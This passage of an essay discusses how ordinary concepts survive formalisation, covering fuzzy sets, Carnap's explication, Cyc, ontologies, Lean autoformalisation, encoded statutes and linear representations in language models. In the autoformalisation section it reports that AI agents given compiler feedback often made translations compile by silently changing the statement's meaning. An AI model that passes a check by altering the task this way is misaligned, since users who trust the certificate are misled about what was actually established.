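Defenders of fuzzy sets reply that the experiment measured typicality rather than membership. A guppy is an untypical fish, but it is certainly a fish, and someone's pet guppy is certainly a pet. Both degrees of membership are therefore 1, and the minimum rule correctly makes it a pet fish to degree 1. This reply saves the rule as an account of membership, but it gives up the typicality ratings that had made degrees seem attractive. Hampton (2007) concludes that fuzzy logic has been of little value in explaining how people reason with vague concepts.

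Defenders of prototypes, the typical cases around which Rosch thought people organise their categories, blame fuzzy logic instead. Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype Theory and Compositionality*, argue that many of the problems are intrinsic to fuzzy set theory and that most of them disappear without it. For example, something that is a fish to degree 0.5 is also a non-fish to degree 0.5, so the minimum rule makes it "a fish and not a fish" to degree 0.5, when the answer should be zero. A rival approach, supervaluation, uses all the reasonable exact definitions of "fish". Nothing is both a fish and not a fish under any of them, so the contradiction gets zero. But if degrees of typicality are the proportions of exact definitions that a thing satisfies, supervaluation cannot explain why a guppy is more typical as a pet fish than as a fish, because the guppy cannot count as both a pet and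 a fish more often than it counts as a fish.

Explaining the guppy requires letting the words in a phrase affect each other. Smith, Osherson and two colleagues do this in *Combining Prototypes*, which models adjective–noun phrases. In their model, "brown" changes the prototype of an apple, which is normally red or green, so that a brown apple matches it very well. The model is as exact as fuzzy logic and much closer to the ratings. *Combining Prototypes* also argues that a concept includes more than its prototype, so even a perfect model of typicality would leave part of "apple" untranslated.

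### Carnap's answer

Rudolf Carnap accepted that making a concept exact changes it, and he saw no harm in this. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he described *explication*, which replaces an inexact concept, the *explicandum*, with a more exact one, the *explicatum*. One first settles informally which use of a word is meant, for instance "fish" as the animal rather than the zodiac sign, and then gives explicit rules for the new concept in the terms of the theory where it will be used. An explicatum can be better or worse for a purpose, but there is no single correct one.

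Carnap's own example was the replacement of "fish" by a biological concept that he called *piscis*. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, defines it for simplicity as a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. (An axolotl would pass, so a working biologist would need more.) Carnap judged such replacements by four standards, all of them matters of degree:

- *Similarity.* People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Trout and sharks are both fish and piscis. Whales, which Carnap took to be fish in the everyday sense, are not piscis, and he allowed even large differences of this kind.
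- *Exactness.* The new concept has explicit rules, here in the vocabulary of biology.
- *Fruitfulness.* It allows many general statements. Whales breathe air, suckle their young and keep a constant body temperature, so a biologist who counts them as fish can say much less about fish in general.
- *Simplicity.* If two candidates do equally well on the other standards, the one with the simpler definition and simpler laws is preferable.

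These standards can conflict. In the whale example, Carnap gave up similarity for fruitfulness. He also required the new concept to be more precise than the old one, but Brun argues that piscis would be an improvement even if it were as vague as "fish", because its value lies in where it draws the boundary. Brun therefore requires only that the new concept be unambiguous, free of contradiction and no vaguer than the old one.

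Piscis fails as a translation of the everyday concept of fish because, by design, it has a different extension and supports different inferences. Carnap therefore does not dispute the argument's conclusion, only the assumption that every change is a distortion. Whether a change does harm depends on the purpose, as faithfulness does in general. Brun's example is the botanical concept of a berry, which excludes strawberries and includes bananas and aubergines. This concept is good for botany but useless for making jam, so anyone explicating "berry" should say beforehand which deviations the task permits.

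### Whether explication changes the subject

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher who studied ordinary language, objected in 1963 that replacing ordinary concepts with exact scientific ones would "change the subject" rather than solve the typical philosophical problem. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder reconstructs the reasoning behind the remark with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is mistaken, so the plate seems to be neither. If we replace "warm" and "cold" with temperature, which a thermometer measures, the puzzle disappears, because when Jessica and Luke disagree about the temperature, at least one of them is wrong. But for Strawson, a solution has to find the faulty step in the original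 argument and explain why it looked sound, and replacing the words does neither.

Carnap had two answers to Strawson's objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* reports his view that many such problems arise only from the imprecision of ordinary language, so a problem that disappears in a better language was never a real one. He also compared ordinary language to a pocketknife and an explicated concept to a microtome, which cuts very thin slices. He argued that nobody would accuse a bacteriologist who uses a microtome of evading the correct use of the pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, thinks this comparison misses Strawson's point, because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, while someone puzzled by an ordinary concept wants to understand that concept.

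Maher replies that working with an exact concept can teach people something about the ordinary one. His example is Jean Nicod's claim that a law of the form "All F are G" becomes more probable when someone observes a thing that is both F and G. Trying to state this exactly shows that it is incomplete, since the effect depends on what else the observer knows. Maher then defined an exact measure of confirmation and proved that, with no background evidence, the claim is false. Because his measure had matched the ordinary concept in other cases, this was some reason to think the ordinary claim was false too. Finally, he translated the proof back into ordinary terms and found that it still made sense. This step completes a round trip between the ordinary and exact concepts, and it counts as evidence because it could have failed.

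A puzzle about "confirms" that Carnap treated goes further towards meeting Strawson's demand. Let E be that a tossed coin lands heads, and H that a certain lottery ticket wins:

1. E confirms "E and H", because it establishes half of it.
2. Evidence that confirms a claim also confirms whatever follows from that claim.
3. H follows from "E and H", so E confirms H.

By this reasoning, any evidence confirms anything. Carnap separated two exact concepts of confirmation. Evidence may make a claim *more probable* than it was, or it may make the claim *likely*, with a probability above some threshold such as 0.5. Suppose the ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning. Heads raises the probability of "heads and a win" from 0.005 to 0.01, so step 1 is true if "confirms" means "makes more probable" but false if it means "makes likely". Step 2 is true for "makes likely", because whatever follows from a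 claim is at least as probable as the claim. It is false for "makes more probable", because the ticket's chance of winning is 0.01 before and after the toss. The argument looked sound because each step is true under one of the meanings, but it fails because neither meaning makes both steps true.

Strawson's answer to cases like this one was that a constructed concept close to the ordinary one may help, but the main task is to explain how the two are related. Here, that means noticing that people use "confirms" in two ways. Pinder adds that Maher's method keeps both concepts in use, whereas Strawson objected to discarding the ordinary one. Both points seem right, although without the probabilities it would be hard to tell which step needs which meaning. A biologist can adopt piscis and forget about "fish", but a programmer who writes the rule for piscis and labels the output "fish" has made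 a claim about the everyday concept, and should tell users that the rule excludes whales.

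## Formalising knowledge at scale

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down in logic what every adult takes for granted, so that a program could draw the conclusions a person would. It is probably the most ambitious attempt to put ordinary concepts into a formal language by hand.

### Common sense written by hand

Lenat (1995) wanted Cyc to contain facts such as that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because every reader knows them, so Cyc's staff looked for them in ordinary texts by asking what the writer had assumed readers knew. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn while its head is still wet. Readers take "its"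 to mean the horse's, but if "head" is replaced with "roof", they take it to mean the barn's, so they must know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff generalised each such fact as far as they could, in this case to "animals have heads", before writing it in logic.

Lenat and Marcus work through one inference in detail. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The axiom that people love their children looks like this, where ∀ means "for every":

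∀x ∀y ((Person(x) ∧ Parent(x, y)) → Loves(x, y))

The word "first" becomes a condition that there is no earlier event in which the daughter walked. With five more axioms, a program can reason as follows:

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves the girl.
2. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that she walked.
3. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
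4. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, so the person is happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

Nearly all of Cyc's rules hold only by default, so even when every step is valid, the result is an argument for the conclusion rather than a proof. When arguments conflict, Cyc uses the more specific one. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, most people in Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc then infers that Fred speaks Basque. Default rules are closer to everyday generalisation than SUMO's axiom that every vertebrate has a spinal column, because Cyc's staff can add the hagfish as an exception and keep the rule.

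Exceptions don't help when two contradictory statements are both right in their own setting. For example, there are Jedi in *Star Wars* but none in the real world. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a program that held both claims together could prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Cyc therefore divides its assertions into contexts, or *microtheories*, each of which must be consistent but may contradict others. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) describes another AI system with microtheories, in which a user can, for example, store two incompatible models of physics and query them separately.

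Contexts also inherit assertions from more general contexts. What holds for hockey in general holds for Canadian professional hockey, so a careless assertion in a general context spreads to everything below it. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts in 2023. They allow a formal language to keep both the cook's "fish" and the zoologist's "fish", each with its own inferences, but somebody still has to decide which context a question belongs to. Lenat and Marcus also mention a harder version of this problem, which is deciding in which contexts the program should conclude Q if P is true in one context and "P implies Q" is true in another.

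Cyc reportedly took 2,000 person-years and contains tens of millions of hand-written assertions. It would have needed many more without general rules. For example, 10,000 kinds of living thing form about 50 million pairs, and nearly every pair would need its own assertion that the two kinds share no members, such as "no moose is a mouse". Those assertions can be replaced by one rule that two groups in the biological classification share no members unless one contains the other.

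Cyc's supporters point out that it can show every step behind an answer and the source of each premise. Lenat and Marcus report that, in a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for causal chains that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases, and that researchers could then check the intermediate predictions against patient records. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the system flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and people who sit next to each other know each other. After Lenat's death, Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that he did not expect Cyc to replace language models, but that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense still had to be done.

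Critics have judged the Cyc project as a whole. Liu's essay *Cyc*, a self-described obituary, puts the cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence after 40 years. The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) calls the effort impressive but concludes that Cyc never became a generally useful commonsense service, partly because questions in natural language never quite match its precise concepts. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a complaint that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contains and can do.

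The lack of an evaluation matters most for judging faithfulness. The smiling parent example shows that a formal language can represent a piece of common sense well enough to support the right conclusion. But Lenat and Marcus chose that example themselves, and without an independent test nobody can tell how many of the other assertions would do as well.

### What a logic can express and how fast a machine can reason in it

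"Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and they do not share one mother. Logic separates the two by the order of "there is" and "for every":

∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → King(x, y))
∀y (Swede(y) → ∃x Mother(x, y))

A knowledge graph, a database of links such as "Karin is the mother of Anna", can record each Swede's mother but cannot express the fact that every Swede has one. Cyc's language can express that, as well as what one government hopes another believes about the plans of a third. Lenat and Marcus consider this range indispensable because people say such things all the time. However, reasoning in such expressive languages is slow.

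In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (1984), Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque studied a tiny language that builds concepts with "and", "all" and "some". One concept *subsumes* another if their descriptions alone guarantee that everything that fits the second also fits the first. For example, "person with a child" subsumes "person with a child, all of whose children are doctors". To check this, a program takes each part of the more general description and looks for its match in the more specific one. This takes on the order of n² steps for descriptions of length n, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work.

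Now add one operator, which turns "child" into "child who is rich", and compare two concepts:

- *A*: a person all of whose children are doctors
- *B*: a person all of whose children are rich, and all of whose rich children are doctors

Every B is an A, but no single part of B matches "all of whose children are doctors", so the program has to combine two parts to find the match. Longer descriptions may require combining many. Brachman and Levesque proved that deciding subsumption in the extended language is at least as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is true in every possible case. Every known method takes an exponential number of steps in the worst case, and 40 yes-or-no properties already have over a trillion combinations.

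It is hard to predict by intuition which additions to a description language will make reasoning slow. Brachman and Levesque found that reasoning stayed fast after two additions that together make it possible to define "a person with at least two grandchildren". Nebel (1988) later concluded that such reasoning is intractable for any nontrivial description language. These results concern the worst case, and many ontologies used in practice are far from it. Still, an OWL reasoner is guaranteed only to finish, not to finish in a practical amount of time.

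Cyc's designers kept the expressive language and added shortcuts. By 2023 Cyc had more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. For example, one reasoner checks whether Austin is in the Milky Way by looking up a stored list of everything that contains Austin, instead of following the chain from city to state to country and onwards. A general theorem prover was supposed to handle whatever these reasoners could not. Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out. His team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

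The inference test applies separately to Cyc's logic and to the program that runs it. A sentence in Cyc's language may imply everything that the English sentence implies, while the running program never reaches some of those conclusions, so the machine's behaviour can be unfaithful even when the translation into logic is faithful.

### General ontologies that disagree

A fast and expressive language would still need basic categories. *Upper ontologies* supply the most general ones, such as object, process and quality, so that people can link databases about hospitals, proteins or museums. Two of the best known are DOLCE (Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering) and BFO (Basic Formal Ontology). DOLCE comes from the Italian laboratory that wrote the axiom for fish. Barry Smith and colleagues developed BFO, which is popular in biomedicine.

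DOLCE and BFO both begin by dividing things that last from things that happen. A heart is wholly present at every moment it exists, while a heartbeat has earlier and later parts. DOLCE's terms for the two are *endurant* and *perdurant*, and BFO's are *continuant* and *occurrent*. A translator can swap these names, but a slow heartbeat is harder to translate. In DOLCE a process can have qualities, so the slowness belongs to the heartbeat. In BFO only continuants have qualities, so a modeller has to give the heart some property or define slow heartbeats as a special kind of process.

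DOLCE and BFO differ more deeply over objects. Suppose a sculptor buys a lump of clay on Monday, shapes it into a statue on Tuesday and squashes it on Wednesday. The clay existed on Monday and still exists on Wednesday, but the statue existed only in between. If one thing can't have two different histories, the clay and the statue were two things. In DOLCE, they are distinct endurants in the same place, and the clay *constitutes* the statue. BFO has no constitution relation, and the example is most naturally described in its terms as a single material entity that is a lump throughout and a statue for a day.

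So a program counting the objects on the pedestal gets two under DOLCE and one under this reading of BFO. A translation from DOLCE to BFO sends "the clay" and "the statue" to the same entity, so the translation back has no rule for choosing between them. The variable for "round or red" failed the round trip for the same reason.

DOLCE is meant to capture the categories behind language and common sense, and people talk about ruining a statue without ruining the clay. BFO is meant to capture what the sciences describe, and weighing what is on the pedestal gives no evidence of a second object. Someone who needs both can store them as separate theories, as Cyc does with its contexts, but conclusions in one then do not automatically carry over to the other.

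In 2026 *Constituting What Counts* proposed, in DOLCE's terms, that people should decide which endurants there are and machines should infer the perdurants that involve them. In a hospital, for example, staff would specify the patients, beds and infusion pumps, and a system would infer that one patient was recovering and another getting worse. The argument is normative. People are accountable for what happens and have a stake in the situation, so the machine's reasoning should concern things that people have recognised, even though machines may well be able to pick out objects for themselves.

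The proposal would make a system's conclusions easier to question, because each would be about something on an agreed list. But agreeing on the list is the hard part, because the quarrel over the statue is about endurants. A fixed list can also leave out something important. If three patients belong to a cluster of infections that nobody has noticed, the system would need a way to propose the cluster as a new entry.

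### Turning mathematics into a proof language

Writing axioms by hand is slow, and language models could do it instead. Lenat and Marcus describe an early trial in which someone asked GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's language a question about whether a person had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output briefly amazed the Cyc team, until they saw that nothing in it represented the person and that the date was what touched the blue object.

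Mathematics provides a cleaner test, because its concepts already have exact definitions and vagueness can't take the blame for a bad translation. *Automatic formalisation*, or autoformalisation, usually targets the proof language Lean. A typical system works like this:

1. A language model reads a statement in ordinary mathematical English and looks for the matching definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
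2. It writes the statement in Lean, with a placeholder where the proof will go.
3. Lean's compiler checks that the symbols exist and fit together. If they don't, the model receives the error messages and tries again.
4. A person or another program looks for a proof, and Lean checks each step of it.

None of these steps compares the Lean statement with the English one. Take the sentence "If every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, then every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes." It is true and easy to prove. Subtract 3 from the odd number to get an even number greater than 2, write that as two primes, and add the 3 back as the third. In simplified Lean notation the sentence becomes

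(∀ n, Even n → n > 2 → TwoPrimes n) → (∀ m, Odd m → m > 5 → ThreePrimes m)

Now suppose the model drops the hypothesis that n is even:

(∀ n, n > 2 → TwoPrimes n) → (∀ m, Odd m → m > 5 → ThreePrimes m)

This compiles, and it has a proof that never mentions odd numbers. The number 3 is greater than 2 but is not the sum of two primes, because the smallest such sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The assumption is therefore false, and a conditional with a false assumption is true whatever its conclusion, even 0 = 1. Lean would certify the theorem, and a user who saw only the certificate would believe it established the English sentence. A second translator who put the Lean version back into English without seeing the original would expose the missing "even".

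More often, a dropped hypothesis makes a statement false, so the search for a proof fails and someone may notice. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. The English statement was that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. A mathematician takes this to be about invertible matrices, but an AI agent left that condition out of its Lean version. Mathlib defines an inverse for every square matrix, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix is therefore closed under products and these inverses, but it does not contain the identity.

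The agent had used Mathlib's official symbol for the inverse. That symbol stands for something like one of Carnap's replacements, which agrees with the mathematicians' inverse wherever one exists and has a stipulated value everywhere else. A human concept and its machine counterpart can therefore both be exact without being the same. People can also disagree about how much such a difference matters, as when three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points.

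### Measuring how often the meaning survives

To find out how common such errors are, Zhang and colleagues collected 227 statements from four open university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. To check this criterion, three reviewers who did not see the automatic grades judged 59 translations by another system. The majority of reviewers agreed with the criterion on 54 translations (91.5%), confirming 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections.

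The systems in the table include GPT-5.2 with a single attempt and as an agent that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages, along with two newer models that had a single attempt each:

| System | Compiles | Accepted | Rejected translations that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
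| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

The agent's errors show that when a system revises a translation to make it compile, it can remove an error message either by repairing the statement or by changing it into a different one. In a separate comparison, giving GPT-5.2 only Lean's feedback raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203. The number that also passed the test of meaning rose from 45 to 127, while the number that compiled but failed it rose from 9 to 76.

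A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attributed only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejections to translation errors and most of the others to mistakes by the judge, here GPT-5.2 alone. A judge that was good enough for older models can become unreliable for newer ones, even if its error rates stay the same, because fewer of the translations are unfaithful. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a system's output is unfaithful, then out of 1,000 translations the judge rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are right. If only 1% is unfaithful, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so only 8% are right.

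These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the newer models do. Opus reviewed its own translations, nobody reviewed the ones that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. On the translations that people had also labelled, the review missed about one error in six. Even so, the improvement is large. *Safe* (2025) used a system to formalise single steps of mathematical solutions. About seven in ten compiled, and a small language model judged 80.9% of those to be faithful, so a little under 60% of all the steps passed both tests. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and *Safe* relied on a model's judgment, whereas Zhang and colleagues also had human labels.

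A logical proof is a stricter check than a model's opinion. If a trusted Lean version of a statement exists, a program can try to prove that it and the new translation imply each other, which is the inference test run in both directions. Success shows that the two are equivalent, but failure is inconclusive because the program may not have found the proof. When Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations this way, the program proved 113 pairs equivalent and left 70 undecided. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) addresses this weakness by replacing the single trusted version with a set of auxiliary theorems and checking implications to and from them. It reports 98.8% agreement with experts.

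All of these measures depend on people who can read both languages, and little of their work is available. *MechAlign* (2026) lists one set of 3,752 annotated examples, but the set it mentions for graduate-level mathematics has only 200. The English source can also be flawed. Of the 227 textbook statements, 18 were false as written or had lost necessary context, and it is unclear whether a faithful translation should correct such flaws or preserve them.

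### Statutes and ordinary language

Statutes lie between mathematics and everyday speech, because they define many of their terms and leave others to officials and judges. In the best-known attempt to encode one, Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, wrote a large part of Britain's 1981 nationality law as rules that a computer could run. The Act's opening provision makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect a citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a citizen or settled there. Simplified, with ∨ for "or" and t for the date of birth, this becomes

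BornInUK(x, t) ∧ AfterCommencement(t) ∧ Parent(z, x) ∧ (Citizen(z, t) ∨ Settled(z, t)) → Citizen(x, t)

The formula follows the wording closely but is wrong on its own. Suppose the father was the only parent who qualified and he died a month before the birth. At the time of the birth he is neither a citizen nor settled anywhere, so the program denies the child citizenship. Under section 48, near the end of the Act, the father's status at his death counts in such cases. A programmer who works through a statute clause by clause can omit a provision as easily as a language model drops "even", and a compiler will not detect the omission.

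Other provisions need more than standard logic. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A logic program can handle this by assuming the contrary is false unless it can prove otherwise. If someone later traces the parents and neither qualifies, the conclusion lapses, much as Cyc's default conclusions do.

The Act also uses phrases it does not define, such as "good character", which it requires of people who apply for naturalisation. The program can ask its user whether the applicant is of good character, or answer that she qualifies if she is. Either way, it preserves the inferences that involve the phrase and leaves the official to decide who meets the description. That seems the right translation, because the legislature also left the decision to the official, and a programmer who replaced the phrase with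 "no convictions in the past ten years" would be making law.

Philip Leith objected to such projects in 1986, arguing that no legal rule is clear until somebody interprets it, even one that looks as if a machine could apply it. The law's history gives him some support. Egg donation left it unclear who counted as a child's "mother", so the nationality Act now has to stipulate that she is the woman who gives birth. But encoding a statute can expose such gaps, and it can also catch mistakes in software that already applies the law. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) presented a programming language for legislation in *Catala*. They encoded the French rules on family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation.

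These fields differ most in who can say that a translation is wrong. Mathematicians can usually agree on what a theorem means, and can then use Lean to prove that two versions of it are equivalent. A court ultimately decides what a statute means, but it may not rule until years after the program has gone into use. Ordinary concepts have no such authority, and Cyc's staff checked each axiom by hand against their own sense of what people take for granted.

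## Concepts as directions and regions in a space

A logical formula classifies an eel as a fish or not a fish, without representing its resemblance to a snake. Geometry can represent resemblance as distance between points. Psychologists and philosophers who take this approach usually treat a concept as a region containing everything close enough to a typical case. Neural network researchers usually treat it as a direction, and things further along it have more of the concept. The two treatments are equivalent for some purposes, but they give different results for extreme cases and for concepts with several neighbours.

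### Regions around prototypes

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed the theory of *conceptual spaces*. The axes are qualities in which things can differ, such as weight or hue, and psychologists determine each axis's shape by experiment. Perceived weight is a line that starts at zero, while hue is a circle, because red shades through yellow, green and blue back to red. As Hernández-Conde explains in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, points represent objects, regions represent concepts, and objects that are farther apart are less similar. *Concept Formation* adds Gärdenfors's main condition, that a natural category is a *convex* region, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If two vessels are cups, every vessel between them in the space is also a cup, so someone who has seen only those two already knows something about the others.

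Prototypes can explain why regions would be convex. Suppose a typical cup is 8 cm wide and 10 cm high, and a typical bowl is 14 cm wide and 6 cm high. Each vessel belongs to the nearer prototype, so the boundary consists of the points equally far from both. For width w and height h, these satisfy

(w − 8)² + (h − 10)² = (w − 14)² + (h − 6)²

The squared terms cancel, leaving the straight line 3w − 2h = 17. A vessel 10 cm wide and 8 cm high gives 30 − 16 = 14, which is less than 17, so it is a cup. Assigning each point to its nearest prototype divides the space into a Voronoi tessellation, whose regions are always convex if distance is the ordinary straight-line kind. This also allows for the typicality that Rosch measured, since a vessel can be nearer to the prototype or further from it.

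Hernández-Conde objects that people may not use ordinary distance, or may weight distances differently for different concepts. Suppose they tolerate more variety in bowls, so that distances from the typical bowl count half. A tube half a centimetre wide and 15 cm high is about 9.0 from the typical cup and 16.2 from the typical bowl. Halving the second distance gives 8.1, so the tube counts as a bowl. But the typical cup lies on the straight line between the tube and the typical bowl, so the region for bowls is no longer convex. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* considers a weaker condition, that straight lines from some central point to every other point of the region stay inside it, and the region for bowls fails that too. Gärdenfors replied that nearest prototypes are one possible explanation of convexity, and that experiments have to decide which explanation is best. Calling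 a tube a bowl is absurd, which counts against this weighting but doesn't show that people weight all concepts equally.

Conceptual spaces were also meant for machines. Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual spaces as a framework for knowledge representation*, offered them as the higher-level theory of representation that neural networks largely lacked. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) places them between symbols and perception, so that a symbol such as FISH gets its meaning from a region instead of being an arbitrary token. The theory has done best with concepts close to perception, such as colours. The concept of a clock depends on function instead, since an hourglass and a digital watch look nothing alike but both tell the time. Gärdenfors has proposed describing functions through the actions that objects allow, and actions as patterns of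 forces, but it is still unclear how many abstract concepts fit into such a space.

### Directions in activation space

With only two prototypes, a region amounts to a direction with a threshold. The formula 3w − 2h is a score along the direction (3, −2), and everything above 17 is a bowl. But a higher score doesn't always mean that a thing is closer to the typical bowl. A trough 40 cm wide and 10 cm high scores 100, while the typical bowl scores 30, yet by distance the trough is a very poor bowl, 26 cm from the prototype. Adding a typical plate, 24 cm wide and 2 cm high, as a third prototype gives the bowl region a second edge, at 5w − 2h = 87, so one direction with one threshold can no longer describe the region.

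The *linear representation hypothesis* says, in its best-known form, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the term's popularity to a 2022 paper that put it this way. They count 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The simplest method of finding such a direction is to subtract one average from another. The invented activations used earlier were (3, 0, 3) for the trout, (2, 1, 3) for the eel, (2, 4, 3) for the whale and (0, 3, 0) for the sparrow:

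- The average of the two fish is (2.5, 0.5, 3).
- The average of the other two animals is (1, 3.5, 1.5).
- The difference is (1.5, −3, 1.5), which points the same way as (1, −2, 1).

The trout scores 6 along (1, −2, 1), the eel 3, the whale −3 and the sparrow −6. A threshold of 0, halfway between the averages, classifies all four correctly. Adding the difference to the whale's activation gives (3.5, 1, 4.5), which scores 6, the same as the trout.

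Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers had used "linear" for three different claims:

- *Word differences.* The step from "king" to "queen" points in the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman", and so on for every pair of words that differ only in this concept.
- *Readable by a probe.* A weighted sum of the activation gives the *log-odds* of the concept, which is the logarithm of the probability that it applies divided by the probability that it doesn't.
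- *Usable for steering.* Adding a vector to the activation changes this concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

They then proved how the three are related. At its last layer, a language model represents the text so far as a vector λ, and it has a fixed vector γ for each word it could write next. The probability of a word is proportional to e^(λ·γ), where λ·γ is again the sum of the products of matching entries. So the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the differences for all male–female word pairs point the same way, that direction works as a probe for every pair.

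The direction that reads a concept is not always the right one for changing it. Suppose the word vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (0, 2) for "queen", (3, 3) for French "roi" and (3, 5) for "reine". The male–female direction is then (0, 1) and the English–French direction is (1, 1). Start with a text whose vector is (0, −1), which makes "king" the likeliest of the four words:

| Vector added | Log-odds of "queen" against "king" | Log-odds of "roi" against "king" |
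|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −3 |
| (0, 1), the probe's direction | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −3 |

Adding the probe's direction makes "queen" as likely as "king", but it also makes French as likely as English. The vector (−1, 1) changes only the gender, because its product with the English–French direction is zero. Park and colleagues proved that a steering vector must have this property for every concept that can vary independently of the target. They also defined a *causal inner product*, a way of measuring angles that makes independent concepts perpendicular. With this inner product, the vector used to read a concept can be calculated from the vector used to steer it, and vice versa.

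Measuring angles between concepts requires a special method because training doesn't provide one. If someone stretches all the word vectors along one direction and shrinks the text vectors along it to compensate, the model still gives every word the same probability, but the angles between concepts change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If the stretched and unstretched versions count as the same representation, the ordinary angle between two concepts gives no information about the model.

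Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. For 26 of them, including verb forms, plurals, countries and capitals, and pairs of languages, the differences between paired words pointed in much more similar directions than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French–Spanish direction also distinguished French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not. As the researchers added more of the male–female steering vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

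The theorems cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, although many researchers look for concepts in the middle layers. The theorems also require pairs of opposites, and "animal" has no natural opposite. Park et al. extended the approach to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, giving each concept a vector and representing a category as a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides. They estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. A triangle with corners for mammal, bird and fish is a convex region, so this approach helps connect the view of concepts as directions with the view of concepts as regions. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. Right angles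 are weak evidence anyway, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.016 (0 is exactly perpendicular).

### Circles and other curves

The *strong* version of the hypothesis holds that all features are directions, and the *weak* version holds that some are. Lee and colleagues consider the strong version refuted. They consider the weak version almost impossible to refute, since one good example is enough to support it but is little evidence about other concepts or models.

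Days of the week are the best-known counterexample to the strong version. If Monday to Sunday were the numbers 1 to 7 along a direction, Sunday would be farthest from Monday, and two days after Saturday would be 8, which matches no day. On a circle, each day is a turn of about 51 degrees, so moving two days on from Saturday is a turn of about 103 degrees and ends at Monday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found such circles for days and months in language models, in the two dimensions along which the activations varied most. To test whether models use these circles, it studied prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for days and 144 for months.

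A circle is still a mild exception. It lies in a flat plane, so two directions are enough to locate every day on it, and a threshold along another direction in the plane can separate Monday from the other six days. But "day of the week" is not a single quantity with more at one end and less at the other. Gärdenfors's theory can accommodate this, since it already puts hue on a circle, and the weekend would be an arc. Straight-line steering works less well, because halfway from Monday to Thursday the activation is only 22% of the circle's radius from the centre, where there is no day.

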